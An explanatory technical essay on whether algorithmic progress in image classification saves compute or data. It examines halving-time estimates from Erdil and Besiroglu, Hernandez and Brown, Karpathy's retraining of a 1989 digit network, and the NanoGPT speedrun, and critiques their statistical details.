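# Does algorithmic progress save compute or data, and how fast do compute requirements halve?

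## What it means to need less compute or less data

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is improvement in the methods for training models, as distinct from growth in the computing power or data used to train them. Better methods let a developer reach a given performance with less computation, fewer training examples, or both. Erdil and Besiroglu, two researchers at Epoch, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated both savings for image classifiers in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). They concluded that the savings were mostly in compute, and that better algorithms halved the compute requirement every nine months (95% interval: 4 to 25 months).

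### Compute, data and accuracy

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Each time a neural network trains on an image, the computer does two things. In the forward pass it calculates the network's guess at the label. In the backward pass it works out how much each of the network's adjustable numbers (its parameters) contributed to the mistake, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore estimate

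training compute = 3 × (FLOP per forward pass) × (number of epochs) × (number of training images)

where an epoch is one run through the whole training set. For AlexNet, the network that won the field's main recognition contest in 2012, the total is 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or roughly 370 billion operations for every image in the set.

A classifier's training set size is the number of images it is trained on. This number is also a factor in the compute formula above, so a developer who trains on half as many images for the same number of epochs performs half as many operations. But a developer can also increase compute without adding data, by building a larger network or running more epochs, so it makes sense to distinguish savings in compute from savings in data.

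Nearly all the evidence from vision comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people labelled by hand. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full collection held 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. The annual contest used a subset with 1,000 categories. The 2012 version of this subset, which became the usual one, has 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per category), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found only five labelling errors. Because research groups used the same training images and the same test, their results are comparable across years to a degree that is rare in machine learning.

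The nine-month estimate is based on top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's first guess is the right label. Top-1 error is the share for which it is wrong. Many older results use a more lenient score, top-5, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five most confident guesses (*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, 2025). Researchers allowed this leniency because some of the categories, which include 120 breeds of dog in the usual set, are hard to tell apart even for people (*Ristretto*, 2016). AlexNet's top-1 error was about 37%, while its top-5 error was 16.4%. The top-5 error of the winning entries fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

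### A formula with two multipliers

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its compute or size and the amount of training data. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) fitted one on ImageNet. They took ResNet-50, a standard image network with 25.5 million parameters, and made narrower copies, the smallest with about one four-thousandth of the parameters. They trained the copies on subsets ranging from 1/64 of the images to the full dataset. Except where networks did little better than random guessing, the error followed the sum of a term that shrinks as the dataset grows, a term that shrinks as the network grows, and a constant that scaling doesn't reduce. When they fitted the formula only on networks with at most 1/16 of the parameters and 1/8 of the images, its predictions for the larger ones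 were off by 4.5% on average.

Erdil and Besiroglu use a close relative of this law. They put compute in the place of network size, because that fits their collection of models better, and they leave out the constant. Their model then comes to approximately

error ≈ A / C^α + B / D^β

where C is training compute, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α and β are positive numbers that the researchers estimate from the results of real models. The exponents set how quickly extra input pays. Take α = 0.15, which is close to the value that Erdil and Besiroglu found. A tenfold increase in compute then divides the compute term by 10^0.15, or about 1.4, and does so however much compute the developer already had. The data term stays where it was.

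Algorithmic progress enters as a multiplier on each input:

error ≈ A / (G × C)^α + B / (H × D)^β

- Compute-augmenting progress is a rise in G. It is algorithmic change that acts as if the developer had more compute, and the product G × C is the effective compute.
- Data-augmenting progress is a rise in H. It acts as if the developer had more training data, and H × D is the effective data.

Both multipliers equal 1 in a reference year, which for Erdil and Besiroglu is 2012. If G had since reached 10, a training run of 10¹⁷ FLOP would now have the same compute term as a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2012. Their paper uses an equivalent notation, in which A and B fall over the years while C and D keep their plain meaning. The formula allows a single invention to raise both multipliers.

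The word "augmenting" comes from the economics of growth. Acemoglu (2000), in *Labor- and Capital-Augmenting Technical Change*, writes an economy's output as Y = F(MK, NL), where K is capital, L is labour, and M and N represent the state of technology. Technical change that raises only N is labour-augmenting because it lets the same workforce produce what previously required a larger one. A rise in M does the same for capital. Economists in the 1960s were already asking why invention would favour one input over the other, and Acemoglu cites William Fellner's 1961 suggestion that it would tend to save labour because wages were rising. If something similar holds in machine learning, the split between G and H depends on which input was scarce when researchers built the models, and a split measured in one decade need not hold in the next.

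Batch normalization is an example of a saving in compute. It rescales the signals inside a network during training to keep their range steady from one step to the next. *Batch Normalization* (2015) reports that an image network called Inception needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet. With batch normalization alone it needed less than half as many, and a variant with further changes to the training procedure needed one-fourteenth as many. The training images were the same throughout. If each step takes about as much compute with the technique as without it, G rose around fourteenfold for this network at this level of accuracy, though the figure might be different at another level. A developer could also use the gain to reach higher accuracy. One of the batch-normalized networks reached 74.8% after 6 million steps.

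For data, the clearest cases involve vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them with an architecture from language models. They have fewer built-in assumptions about images than the older convolutional networks, so they tend to need more examples. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) introduced DeiT-B, which has the same architecture as an earlier vision transformer, ViT-B, but a training procedure better suited to scarce data. DeiT-B was competitive after training only on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, although the paper that introduced ViT-B had concluded that such networks generalise poorly without large datasets. H therefore rose without a change in architecture. Some versions of DeiT also learned from the outputs of another trained network, so part of their saving in data depended on the compute used to train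 that network.

Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) made that trade explicitly in *How to train your ViT?*. They trained vision transformers on the public ImageNet-21k dataset and matched or beat counterparts trained on JFT-300M, a private Google dataset about ten times larger or more. To make up for the smaller dataset, they used more compute, regularization (penalties and random disturbances that discourage a network from memorising its examples), and random alterations of the training images. Practitioners call these image alterations "data augmentation", which is easily confused with "data-augmenting progress". Data augmentation is one of several methods for achieving such progress.

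### When data is the bottleneck

The distinction matters because a saving helps only in so far as the input it saves was holding the model back. Suppose two developers each have a classifier with an error of 25%. One is short of compute, so that the compute term accounts for 23 points and the data term for 2. The other is short of data and has the reverse. Now both adopt an algorithm that makes compute go ten times as far, with α at 0.15 as before. (The figures are invented.)

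| | Compute term | Data term | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short of compute, before | 23.0 | 2.0 | 25.0 |
| Short of compute, after | 16.3 | 2.0 | 18.3 |
| Short of data, before | 2.0 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Short of data, after | 1.4 | 23.0 | 24.4 |

The same invention cuts one developer's error by 6.7 percentage points and the other's by 0.6. To get from 25% to 24%, the developer who is short of data would have to halve the compute term, which takes about a hundred times as much effective compute. No amount of compute would bring that developer's error down to 23% without more images or better use of the existing ones.

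Rosenfeld and colleagues observed this saturation: for a dataset of fixed size, error fell at first as they enlarged the network, then levelled off at a value that depended on the number of images. Their formula also gives the largest network worth training on a given dataset. With the exponents they fitted on ImageNet (0.75 for data and 0.61 for network size), doubling the images raises that limit about 2.3 times. If the number of epochs stays the same, compute grows with network size multiplied by the number of images, so the amount of compute worth spending rises about 4.7 times. They kept the training settings fixed, so the limit applies to one training procedure, and data-augmenting progress is the kind that would raise it.

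Data-augmenting progress also reduces the compute that a developer needs for a fixed accuracy, which makes the two kinds of progress hard to measure separately. Suppose a model has 15 points of error from the compute term and 10 from the data term, both with an exponent of 0.15, and a new method makes the data ten times as effective. The data term drops to about 7.1 points. The developer can then let the compute term rise to 17.9 and still have an error of 25%, which takes less than a third of the original compute even though G has not changed. So a fall in the compute needed for a fixed accuracy is not enough to prove compute-augmenting progress. Separating the two requires comparing models trained with different amounts of compute and data.

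### From halving times to yearly factors

The halving time is the time algorithmic progress takes to halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. For compute-augmenting progress, it equals the doubling time of effective compute, because when G doubles, the developer can halve C without changing anything else. If the halving time is T months, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year.

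| Halving time | Factor per year | Yearly growth | Continuous log rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8× | 700% | 2.08 |
| 9 months | 2.5× | 152% | 0.92 |
| 16 months | 1.7× | 68% | 0.52 |
| 24 months | 1.41× | 41% | 0.35 |
| 25 months | 1.39× | 39% | 0.33 |

The 9-month row is the 2022 vision estimate, and the 4- and 25-month rows are the ends of its interval. The 16-month row is an estimate that Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown published in 2020, and the 24-month row is the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The interval extends much further on the slow side of the estimate when measured in months, but further on the fast side when measured in yearly factors, because the slow end is a little over half the central factor and the fast end is more than three times as high.

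People often confuse the last two columns because both are percentages. Yearly growth compares the end of a year with its beginning, so growth of 100% means a factor of 2. A continuous log rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so a log rate of 100% means a factor of e, about 2.7. Erdil and Besiroglu use both in the same paper. Their 68.2% per year for the 16-month estimate is yearly growth. Their statement that algorithms expand effective compute by 100.96% each year is a log rate, which means a factor of about 2.7 and a halving time of a little over eight months (the headline figure of nine is an average over many refits of the model). Misreading that 100.96% as yearly growth gives a factor of 2.0 and a halving time of twelve months.

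## Measuring progress by retraining models to a fixed accuracy

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to train newer models until they match an old model's score, then compare the compute used. Hernandez and Brown, then working at OpenAI, did this for image classifiers in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Bixby had earlier made a similar comparison for optimisation software, running 21 years of commercial solvers on the same 1,892 problems and the same hardware. The solvers' speed doubled about every 13 months, though Bixby headed a company that sold one of them and had an incentive to find large gains.

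### AlexNet's score with 44 times less compute

Hernandez and Brown compared AlexNet with 15 later networks. They trained nearly all of them from open-source code with little tuning, and got the figures for one, EfficientNet, from its developers. The target was the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their retrained AlexNet, below the 83.0% they list for the original paper. For each newer network, they counted the epochs until it first matched that score and calculated the compute used up to that point.

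The table shows the networks that set a new record for least compute. The dates come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of such records. The last column is calculated from the dates and the reductions.

| Network | Published | Epochs needed | Compute (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Reduction | Halving time since AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 266 | 1× | |
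| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 61 | 4.3× | 13 months |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 24 | 11× | 17 months |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 13 | 21× | 14 months |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 11 | 25× | 16 months |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 6 | 44× | 15 months |

(AlexNet's total is lower here than the 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP given earlier, probably because of a different convention for counting operations. That doesn't affect the ratios.)

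A 44-fold reduction in the compute requirement equals 5.46 halvings. Over seven years, that is one halving every 15.4 months, slightly less than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown report. In their comparison, Moore's law gives 3.5 doublings over the same period, or a factor of about 11. The two gains multiply, so if hardware kept to that pace, the cost of reaching AlexNet's accuracy fell nearly 500-fold.

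The estimate doesn't depend on EfficientNet, which is reassuring because EfficientNet's designers used an automated search over architectures, and the 44-fold figure leaves out the compute used for that search. But the estimate describes the best network at each date rather than a typical one. VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50 both needed more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, although VGG-11 reached a much higher final accuracy.

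Hernandez and Brown also split each gain into fewer epochs and fewer operations per epoch. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer epochs, but each took 2.6 times as many operations. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer epochs, each with half as many operations. They call the reduction in epochs "data efficiency", but "data" has a different meaning in the two-multiplier formula. All the networks trained on the same images, and going through them fewer times saves compute. Because the number of images never varied, the experiment can't show how the 44-fold gain divides between effective compute (G) and effective data (H).

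This measurement also doesn't establish which inventions mattered most. Hernandez and Brown credit sparser connections, batch normalization, shortcuts between layers, architecture search and better-sized networks, but they tested only a few of these. Shrinking a ResNet-50 to suit the easier target cut its compute 2.1-fold. When they removed batch normalization from a ShuffleNet, the network failed to learn, so they could not report a meaningful ratio.

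OpenAI found faster progress over shorter periods outside image classification. Three years after a 2014 system called Seq2Seq, the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, matched its English-to-French translation score with 61 times less compute, which is a halving every six months. OpenAI didn't retrain either model for this comparison. It divided an existing estimate of Seq2Seq's training compute, 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, by a fifth of the Transformer's 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, because the Transformer's developers said it passed Seq2Seq's score about 20% of the way through training. OpenAI restricted its vision records to ImageNet but set no limit on training data for translation, so some of the gain may reflect more or better text.

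AlphaZero matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero at the board game Go with 8 times less compute about a year later. OpenAI repeated its training run for the video game Dota 2 with 5 times less compute after two months. Hernandez and Brown warn that both cases mostly show single groups improving on their own first attempts. Changes to Dota 2 during the original run had also increased the compute it needed.

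### Why the target matters

Accuracy rises quickly early in training and then levels off, so a small change in the target can change the result a lot. The retrained AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, and the remaining 28 added 0.3 points. If its original developers had stopped at 62 epochs, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain, or a halving every 17 months.

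The training schedule mattered even more. At first, many of the newer networks reached the target at exactly epoch 31, when the schedule cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) tenfold. Hernandez and Brown then lowered the rate smoothly for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

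Higher targets also require far more compute. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) reports 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for 94% accuracy and 7.2 × 10¹⁵ for 96%, which is twenty times as much. This increase alone would not distort a halving time. If compute rose in the same proportion for old and new methods, the ratio between them would be the same at every target.

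Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the ratio changes with the target accuracy. An old model needs only modest extra compute to reach an easy target, so better algorithms appear to contribute little. If the target is hard, the old model may need an enormous amount of compute or may never reach it, and algorithms then appear to explain nearly all of the progress. They calculate that the estimated pace of algorithmic progress can vary about tenfold between an easy and a hard target.

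The formula with two multipliers shows one way this can happen. Suppose a new method makes compute ten times as effective and also cuts the data term from 10 points of error to 8. (The figures are invented, with α at 0.15 as before.) At a target error of 25%, the new method needs 23 times less compute than the old one. At 15% it needs 94 times less, and at 11% about 15,000 times less. The old method can't reach an error of 10%, because its data term alone is 10 points. If the data term had stayed at 10 points, the saving would have been tenfold at every reachable target. So a ratio that grows as the target gets stricter may come from a saving in data that the experiment records as a saving in compute. New architectures that convert extra compute into accuracy at a better rate would have a similar effect.

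Hernandez and Brown tried a second target, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50. They report a 10-fold saving and a halving time of 17 months, and were surprised at how close this was to the AlexNet result. I would not put much weight on the agreement, because a 10-fold saving over the four years they state implies a halving time of 14 months, not 17, and the compute figures in OpenAI's list differ by a factor of 23.

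Evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, suggests that the rate of progress depends strongly on the target. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Dorner that held performance fixed and measured how much experience the program needed, so the study measures savings in data. Efficiency doubled every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and the threshold.

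Whatever the threshold, the measurement also misses the advances that made it reachable, because it starts only when some model has reached it. The 44-fold figure, for example, excludes AlexNet's own large advance over earlier systems. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up an earlier game-playing method to match AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute. They therefore think their result may strongly underestimate progress, but nobody has run the old methods at such a scale to check.

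### A digit classifier from 1989

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fixed an old network's size instead of its accuracy, modernized its training, and measured how far the error fell. The network was a handwritten-digit classifier that Yann LeCun and colleagues published in 1989. It had 9,760 parameters and was trained on 7,291 small greyscale images. The original images appear to be lost, so Karpathy built a substitute from a later collection. His reproduction misread 4.09% of 2,007 test digits, compared with 5.00% in the 1989 paper.

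He then made the following changes one after another, keeping each when he added the next.

| Change | Passes over the training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 method | 23 | 4.09% |
| Loss function designed for choosing among categories | 23 | 4.38% |
| AdamW, a newer procedure for adjusting parameters | 23 | 3.59% |
| Random shifts of the images by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout (randomly silencing some units) and simpler activation functions | 80 | 1.59% |

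The error fell by about 60% with the same network and the same images. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this as a gain without additional compute, which is true of running the finished network, but training it took almost four times as long. The steps that left the number of passes at 23 reduced the error only from 4.09% to 3.59%. But Karpathy found that extra passes with the original method didn't help much, so the newer techniques made the additional compute useful.

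More data also helped. With 50,000 images and 100 passes, the 1989 method reached an error of 2.74%, and the modern techniques reduced that to 1.25%.

The experiment looks mainly like a case of data-augmenting progress. After the switch to AdamW, the network classified every training image correctly but still misclassified 72 test digits, so it was memorising its examples. The largest improvements after that came from shifts and dropout, which both discourage memorisation. The modern method did better with 7,291 images than the old one did with 50,000, so on this comparison it reduced the data needed by a factor of about seven or more. It also processed far fewer images in total, counting repeats. The experiment used one tiny network and very little data, and Karpathy judged every change on the same test digits, so it doesn't give a rate of progress for modern classifiers.

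### Controlled comparisons and what they miss

Retraining is useful because it lets researchers control the comparison between old and new networks. Hernandez and Brown gave both the same images and the same test, with largely the same training settings, and measured the compute needed to reach the target accuracy instead of inferring it from a fitted curve. Published results allow much less control because each research group chooses its own training and evaluation methods.

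But a reimplementation can include later improvements that go unnoticed. The AlexNet code that Hernandez and Brown used probably set the network's starting parameters better than the original did, which would make AlexNet appear to need less compute and progress look slower. Erdil and Besiroglu left reimplementations out of their dataset, partly because they found the reported performance unreliable and partly because newer software libraries might have helped. The concern about libraries seems less serious to me when compute is measured in FLOP, because a library that runs the same operations faster saves time without changing the number of operations.

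Scale is harder to control for. Karpathy also tried a miniature vision transformer with roughly as many parameters and operations as the 1989 network, and it did worse than the older design. By that test, the architecture behind some of the best later classifiers would count as no progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) addresses this by letting an innovation's compute-equivalent gain vary with the amount of compute. This gain is the factor by which compute would have to grow to achieve the same result without the innovation.

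The NanoGPT speedrun, a current version of the fixed-target method, is a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of error as fast as possible on eight GPUs. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, halving about every four and a half months. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that nearly all of the saving came from performing fewer operations, but puts progress at only about 1.6-fold a year, a halving every 17 or 18 months.

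The two rates differ so much because the slower one spreads the gain over the years since 2019, when OpenAI trained GPT-2, the model the contest is based on. I think the longer period is better for estimating the pace of research, because METR finds that most of the early records imported or adapted existing techniques. The contestants were applying in a few months what other people had invented over several years. Even the slower rate comes from a model with about 124 million parameters, and some of the winning techniques may not work on larger ones.

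Willison (2026) quotes an estimate that the cost of training a model to match GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 to $73 in seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. At that rate the cost halves about every nine months, the same as the halving time for compute in vision, but the fall in cost reflects cheaper computing as well as better algorithms.

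## Estimating the halving time from published vision models

Retraining gives a separate estimate for every target accuracy, and each estimate requires new training runs. Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a formula to results that research groups had already published, whatever their accuracy and compute. The nine-month halving time comes from the ratio of two coefficients in that formula. The coefficients are from the last revision of their paper, in August 2023; the first version appeared in 2022.

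### The models and their compute

Erdil and Besiroglu started with data that Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues had collected for *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, a study of how performance depends on computing power. Collecting such data is slow because few researchers report how much compute they used. In the study's 2022 update, Thompson and colleagues found 208 models with ImageNet scores but had operation counts for only 80 of them.

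The extended dataset is small too. Erdil and Besiroglu report 124 models, but it's unclear whether that is the size before or after they extended it. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), their summary for Epoch's website, puts the total at "over a hundred".

They took at most three of the top models from any one paper and left out reimplementations for the reasons given earlier. They also left out models found by automated architecture search, because they expected these to scale differently from the rest. This excluded EfficientNet, the last and most efficient network in Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold comparison.

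The limit of three models per paper stops a group that published a dozen variants from dominating the fit, but it also discards some of the clearest evidence on how extra compute alone affects accuracy. Variants from a single paper share a date and most of their methods, and differ mainly in size. Keeping only the top models also tilts the collection towards large networks.

For most models, Erdil and Besiroglu had to estimate the compute. One method was to count operations, using the formula given earlier. The other used the hardware:

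training compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Erdil and Besiroglu often assumed 0.3 when they had no better information. According to Thompson and colleagues, AlexNet trained on two graphics chips for five to six days. Its 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP therefore averages about half a trillion operations a second on each chip. The hardware method would give the same total if the chips had a peak speed of 1.5 to 1.8 trillion operations a second and a utilisation of 0.3.

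If every compute estimate were too high by the same factor, only the formula's starting level would shift, and the halving time would not change. Errors that drift over time can bias the halving time. For example, if developers learned to run their chips closer to peak speed while the assumed utilisation stayed at 0.3, the hardware method would understate the compute of later models, and the fit would overestimate how much algorithms had improved.

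### Accuracy as a product of two terms

The formula uses the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 for x = 0, 0.88 for x = 2 and 0.98 for x = 4. Erdil and Besiroglu model top-1 accuracy as

accuracy = logistic(C) × logistic(D)

where

C = α1 + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

D = β1 + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × log(data)

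Here C and D are the natural logarithms of effective compute and effective data, whereas in the earlier approximate formula they stood for raw compute and raw data. Before taking logarithms, the researchers divide compute by AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and data by its 1.28 million images, so for AlexNet in 2012 every term except α1 and β1 is zero. The β coefficients play the same role for data as the α coefficients do for compute.

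With the fitted coefficients, logistic(D) is 0.856 for AlexNet's training set and 2012 methods. The formula multiplies the two terms, so no amount of compute would have raised accuracy above about 86% without more images or better use of them.

The exact formula approaches the simpler scaling law when C and D are large. For large x, logistic(x) is close to 1 − e^(−x), so the error is close to e^(−C) + e^(−D). The term e^(−C) is a constant divided by (G × compute)^α_compute, where G = e^((α_year / α_compute) × (year − 2012)) is the multiplier on compute from the earlier formula. The approximation is poor for weak models but improves as accuracy rises. For AlexNet, it gives an error of 58%, compared with 39% from the exact formula. The halving time doesn't depend on the approximation, because G is the same in both versions.

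Erdil and Besiroglu add a random error to each prediction because no formula predicts every network exactly. They add it to the log-odds of accuracy, log(P / (1 − P)), which keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. Their table lists the size of this error as −2.16. A standard deviation can't be negative, so this must be its logarithm, which makes the standard deviation about 0.115. Near AlexNet's accuracy, this means predictions are typically off by two to three percentage points.

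### Priors and coefficients

Erdil and Besiroglu had about a hundred models from which to estimate seven numbers, too few for a plain fit to be fully reliable. They first tried maximum likelihood, which picks the coefficients that make the observed accuracies most probable. To see how stable the results were, they used the bootstrap, refitting the formula to random samples from their dataset in which some models appeared more than once and others not at all. In about 5% of these refits, the coefficients for data took unrealistic values.

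They therefore gave each coefficient a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before fitting. All the priors have a mean of zero. This penalises large coefficients, so a coefficient ends up far from zero only if the data strongly support it. To choose the strength of the penalty, they left out one model at a time, fitted the formula to the rest, and kept the strength that best predicted the omitted models.

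The paper's text says that the priors on the intercepts, α1 and β1, have lower variance than those on the other coefficients, but its equation gives the intercepts a variance of 1 and the others 0.09. If the equation is right, the prior on α_year has a standard deviation of 0.3. The estimate of 0.159 is then only about half a standard deviation from zero, so the prior would pull it toward zero only slightly. If 0.09 were the standard deviation, the pull would be much stronger. It seems more likely that 0.09 is the variance, since Erdil and Besiroglu say that they chose priors with relatively high variance.

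| Coefficient | What it measures | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| α1 | Starting level for compute | 0.889 | 0.584 to 1.920 |
| α_year | Yearly gain in the use of compute | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| α_compute | Gain from more compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| β1 | Starting level for data | 1.783 | 1.194 to 2.315 |
| β_year | Yearly gain in the use of data | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
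| β_data | Gain from more data | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

For AlexNet, these numbers give an accuracy of logistic(0.889) × logistic(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856 = 60.7%. The real figure was about 63%, so the difference is within the usual noise. The same arithmetic separates the effect of better methods from that of more compute. The predictions below are calculated from the table, with the training set fixed at 1.28 million images.

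| Methods of | Compute | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet's | 60.7% |
| 2012 | 100 times AlexNet's | 71.2% |
| 2018 | AlexNet's | 75.1% |
| 2018 | 100 times AlexNet's | 80.7% |

According to the fit, six years of better methods improved performance more than a hundredfold increase in compute would have. Nobody trained most of these hypothetical models, so the formula estimates their performance from real models that differ in date, compute and data all at once.

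### From two coefficients to a halving time

Each year of algorithmic progress adds α_year to C. Doubling the compute adds α_compute × ln 2, because the formula takes the logarithm of compute. The time that progress takes to add as much as a doubling would is therefore

halving time = ln 2 × α_compute / α_year

in years. With the rounded coefficients, this is 0.693 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or about 8.1 months. Neither the accuracy nor the amount of compute appears in the result, so the formula gives the same halving time for small and large models.

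The published figure is a little higher, at 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. Erdil and Besiroglu got it by calculating a halving time for each bootstrap refit and taking the mean.

The mean exceeds 8.1 months because α_year is in the denominator of the halving time. In an invented example, α_compute is 0.15, and half the refits put α_year at 0.10 and half at 0.20. The halving times are then 12.5 and 6.2 months, with a mean of 9.4, while the average α_year of 0.15 would give 8.3. A low α_year lengthens the halving time more than an α_year equally far above the average shortens it, so a few refits with very slow progress can raise the mean noticeably.

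### Why the interval is so wide

The same effect stretches the slow end of the interval, and the distribution of α_year stretches it further, because the interval for α_year reaches 0.131 below the estimate but only 0.053 above it. If α_compute stayed at 0.154, the low end of α_year would mean a halving time of 46 months and the high end one of 6 months. The actual interval is different because α_compute also varies between refits. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the coefficients depend on one another, so the ends of their separate intervals can't simply be combined.

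This is due to a shortage of informative data. Separating the effect of a later date from the effect of more compute requires models from different years with similar compute, or models from the same year with very different compute. Developers generally used more compute over time, so many models in the collection are both newer and larger. Either a larger α_year or a larger α_compute can explain their higher accuracy, and the estimated halving time is sensitive to which one the fit uses.

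The likelihood also had several peaks, meaning that quite different sets of coefficients fitted the models about equally well. Depending on the version of the formula, 2% to 5% of refits ended at a different peak. According to the main text, the priors were enough to remove this problem. According to an appendix, however, the distributions of the coefficients are highly skewed and have more than one peak, so the standard errors should not be read as if the distributions were normal.

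Over ten years, a halving time of 25.4 months reduces the compute requirement about 26-fold, one of 8.95 months about 11,000-fold, and one of 3.55 months about 15 billion-fold. With the last reduction, training a model to AlexNet's accuracy would take some 30 million operations. The lightest networks that Hernandez and Brown retrained use about 140 million just to process a single image, so the 3.55-month halving time can't have held for a decade at this level of accuracy. The 25.4-month figure also looks doubtful at this level, because Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold saving in seven years.

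### Details that a careful reader should question

The coefficient intervals are labeled 95% in the paper's table but 90% in its text, which describes a bootstrap with 100 refits. The discrepancy matters most for α_year, because a low end of 0.028 would be stronger evidence of progress at 95% than at 90%. With only 100 refits, the ends of a 95% interval also depend on the two or three most extreme results on each side, so another 100 random samples could move them a good deal.

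A second mismatch suggests that they did move. Erdil and Besiroglu also report that algorithms expand effective compute by 100.96% a year, with a 95% interval of 24.60% to 215.18%. This is the log rate discussed earlier, α_year / α_compute, so dividing ln 2 by it gives a halving time. The interval converts to a halving time of 3.9 to 34 months, but the published interval is 3.55 to 25.40 months. The two would match exactly if they came from the same refits, because a slower rate always means a longer halving time. They most likely differ because they came from separate sets of random samples. Converting the growth-rate interval would have changed the headline range from "4 to 25 months" to "4 to 34 months".

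Epoch AI has since used the estimate in its *direct approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool. The tool gives the rate for vision as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which is 2.5 times a year or a halving every nine months. The slow end of its 80% interval is 0.244 orders of magnitude a year, or a halving every 15 months. Very slow progress is therefore only a small part of the distribution, even though it covers most of the interval's length in months.

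The steady pace is an assumption. The formula has a single α_year for the whole period, so it would give a constant rate even if progress had come in bursts or slowed down. Erdil and Besiroglu would have preferred to estimate each year separately, but they had too few models, and most were from later years. They say their results don't show that the pace was constant. Because the dates are uneven, the estimate also depends more on the later part of the period than on the years just after AlexNet.

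Errors in the compute estimates probably bias the result towards fast progress. When a variable contains random errors, a fit tends to understate its effect, so α_compute would be too low. Because later models generally used more compute, the fit would also attribute part of the effect of compute to the year, which raises α_year. Both changes shorten the halving time. The size of this bias depends on the accuracy of the compute figures, some of which rely on an assumed utilisation of 0.3 and could easily be off by a factor of two.

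### Nine months or sixteen?

Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months lies inside the interval of 4 to 25 months, so the two results could differ by chance alone, as Erdil and Besiroglu note in their summary. But 16 months is just beyond the slow end of Epoch's 80% interval, so the gap may have another cause. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest two in the paper, and neither is very convincing.

The first is that Hernandez and Brown chose an easy target, AlexNet's accuracy, which makes progress look slow. (The paper gives this as a top-1 accuracy of 36.7%, but that is AlexNet's error rate.) An appendix uses the fitted formula to show how the halving time would vary with the target.

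| Target top-1 accuracy | Halving time in the appendix | Recalculated from the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 7.4 months |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months | out of reach |

The last column uses the coefficients to calculate how fast the compute requirement was falling in 2017 for a training set of 1.28 million images. The close match shows that the halving time varies because of the small yearly gain in the use of data, since α_year and α_compute are the same at every target. That gain saves a great deal of compute when the target is hard. The 88% target lies above the ceiling of about 87% that the data term sets in 2017, so the 0.67-month figure probably reflects a target at the edge of what the formula can reach. The tenfold variation that Erdil and Besiroglu warn about depends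 entirely on the 88% row, since the halving time changes by less than a third between 60% and 84%.

For a target close to AlexNet's accuracy, the formula predicts a halving time of 7.7 months, shorter than the nine-month figure. Hernandez and Brown measured a halving time about twice as long as predicted. If the formula is right, the choice of target can't explain this gap. It might still explain the gap if the formula is wrong about how progress varies with the target, but then the appendix is no evidence for that explanation.

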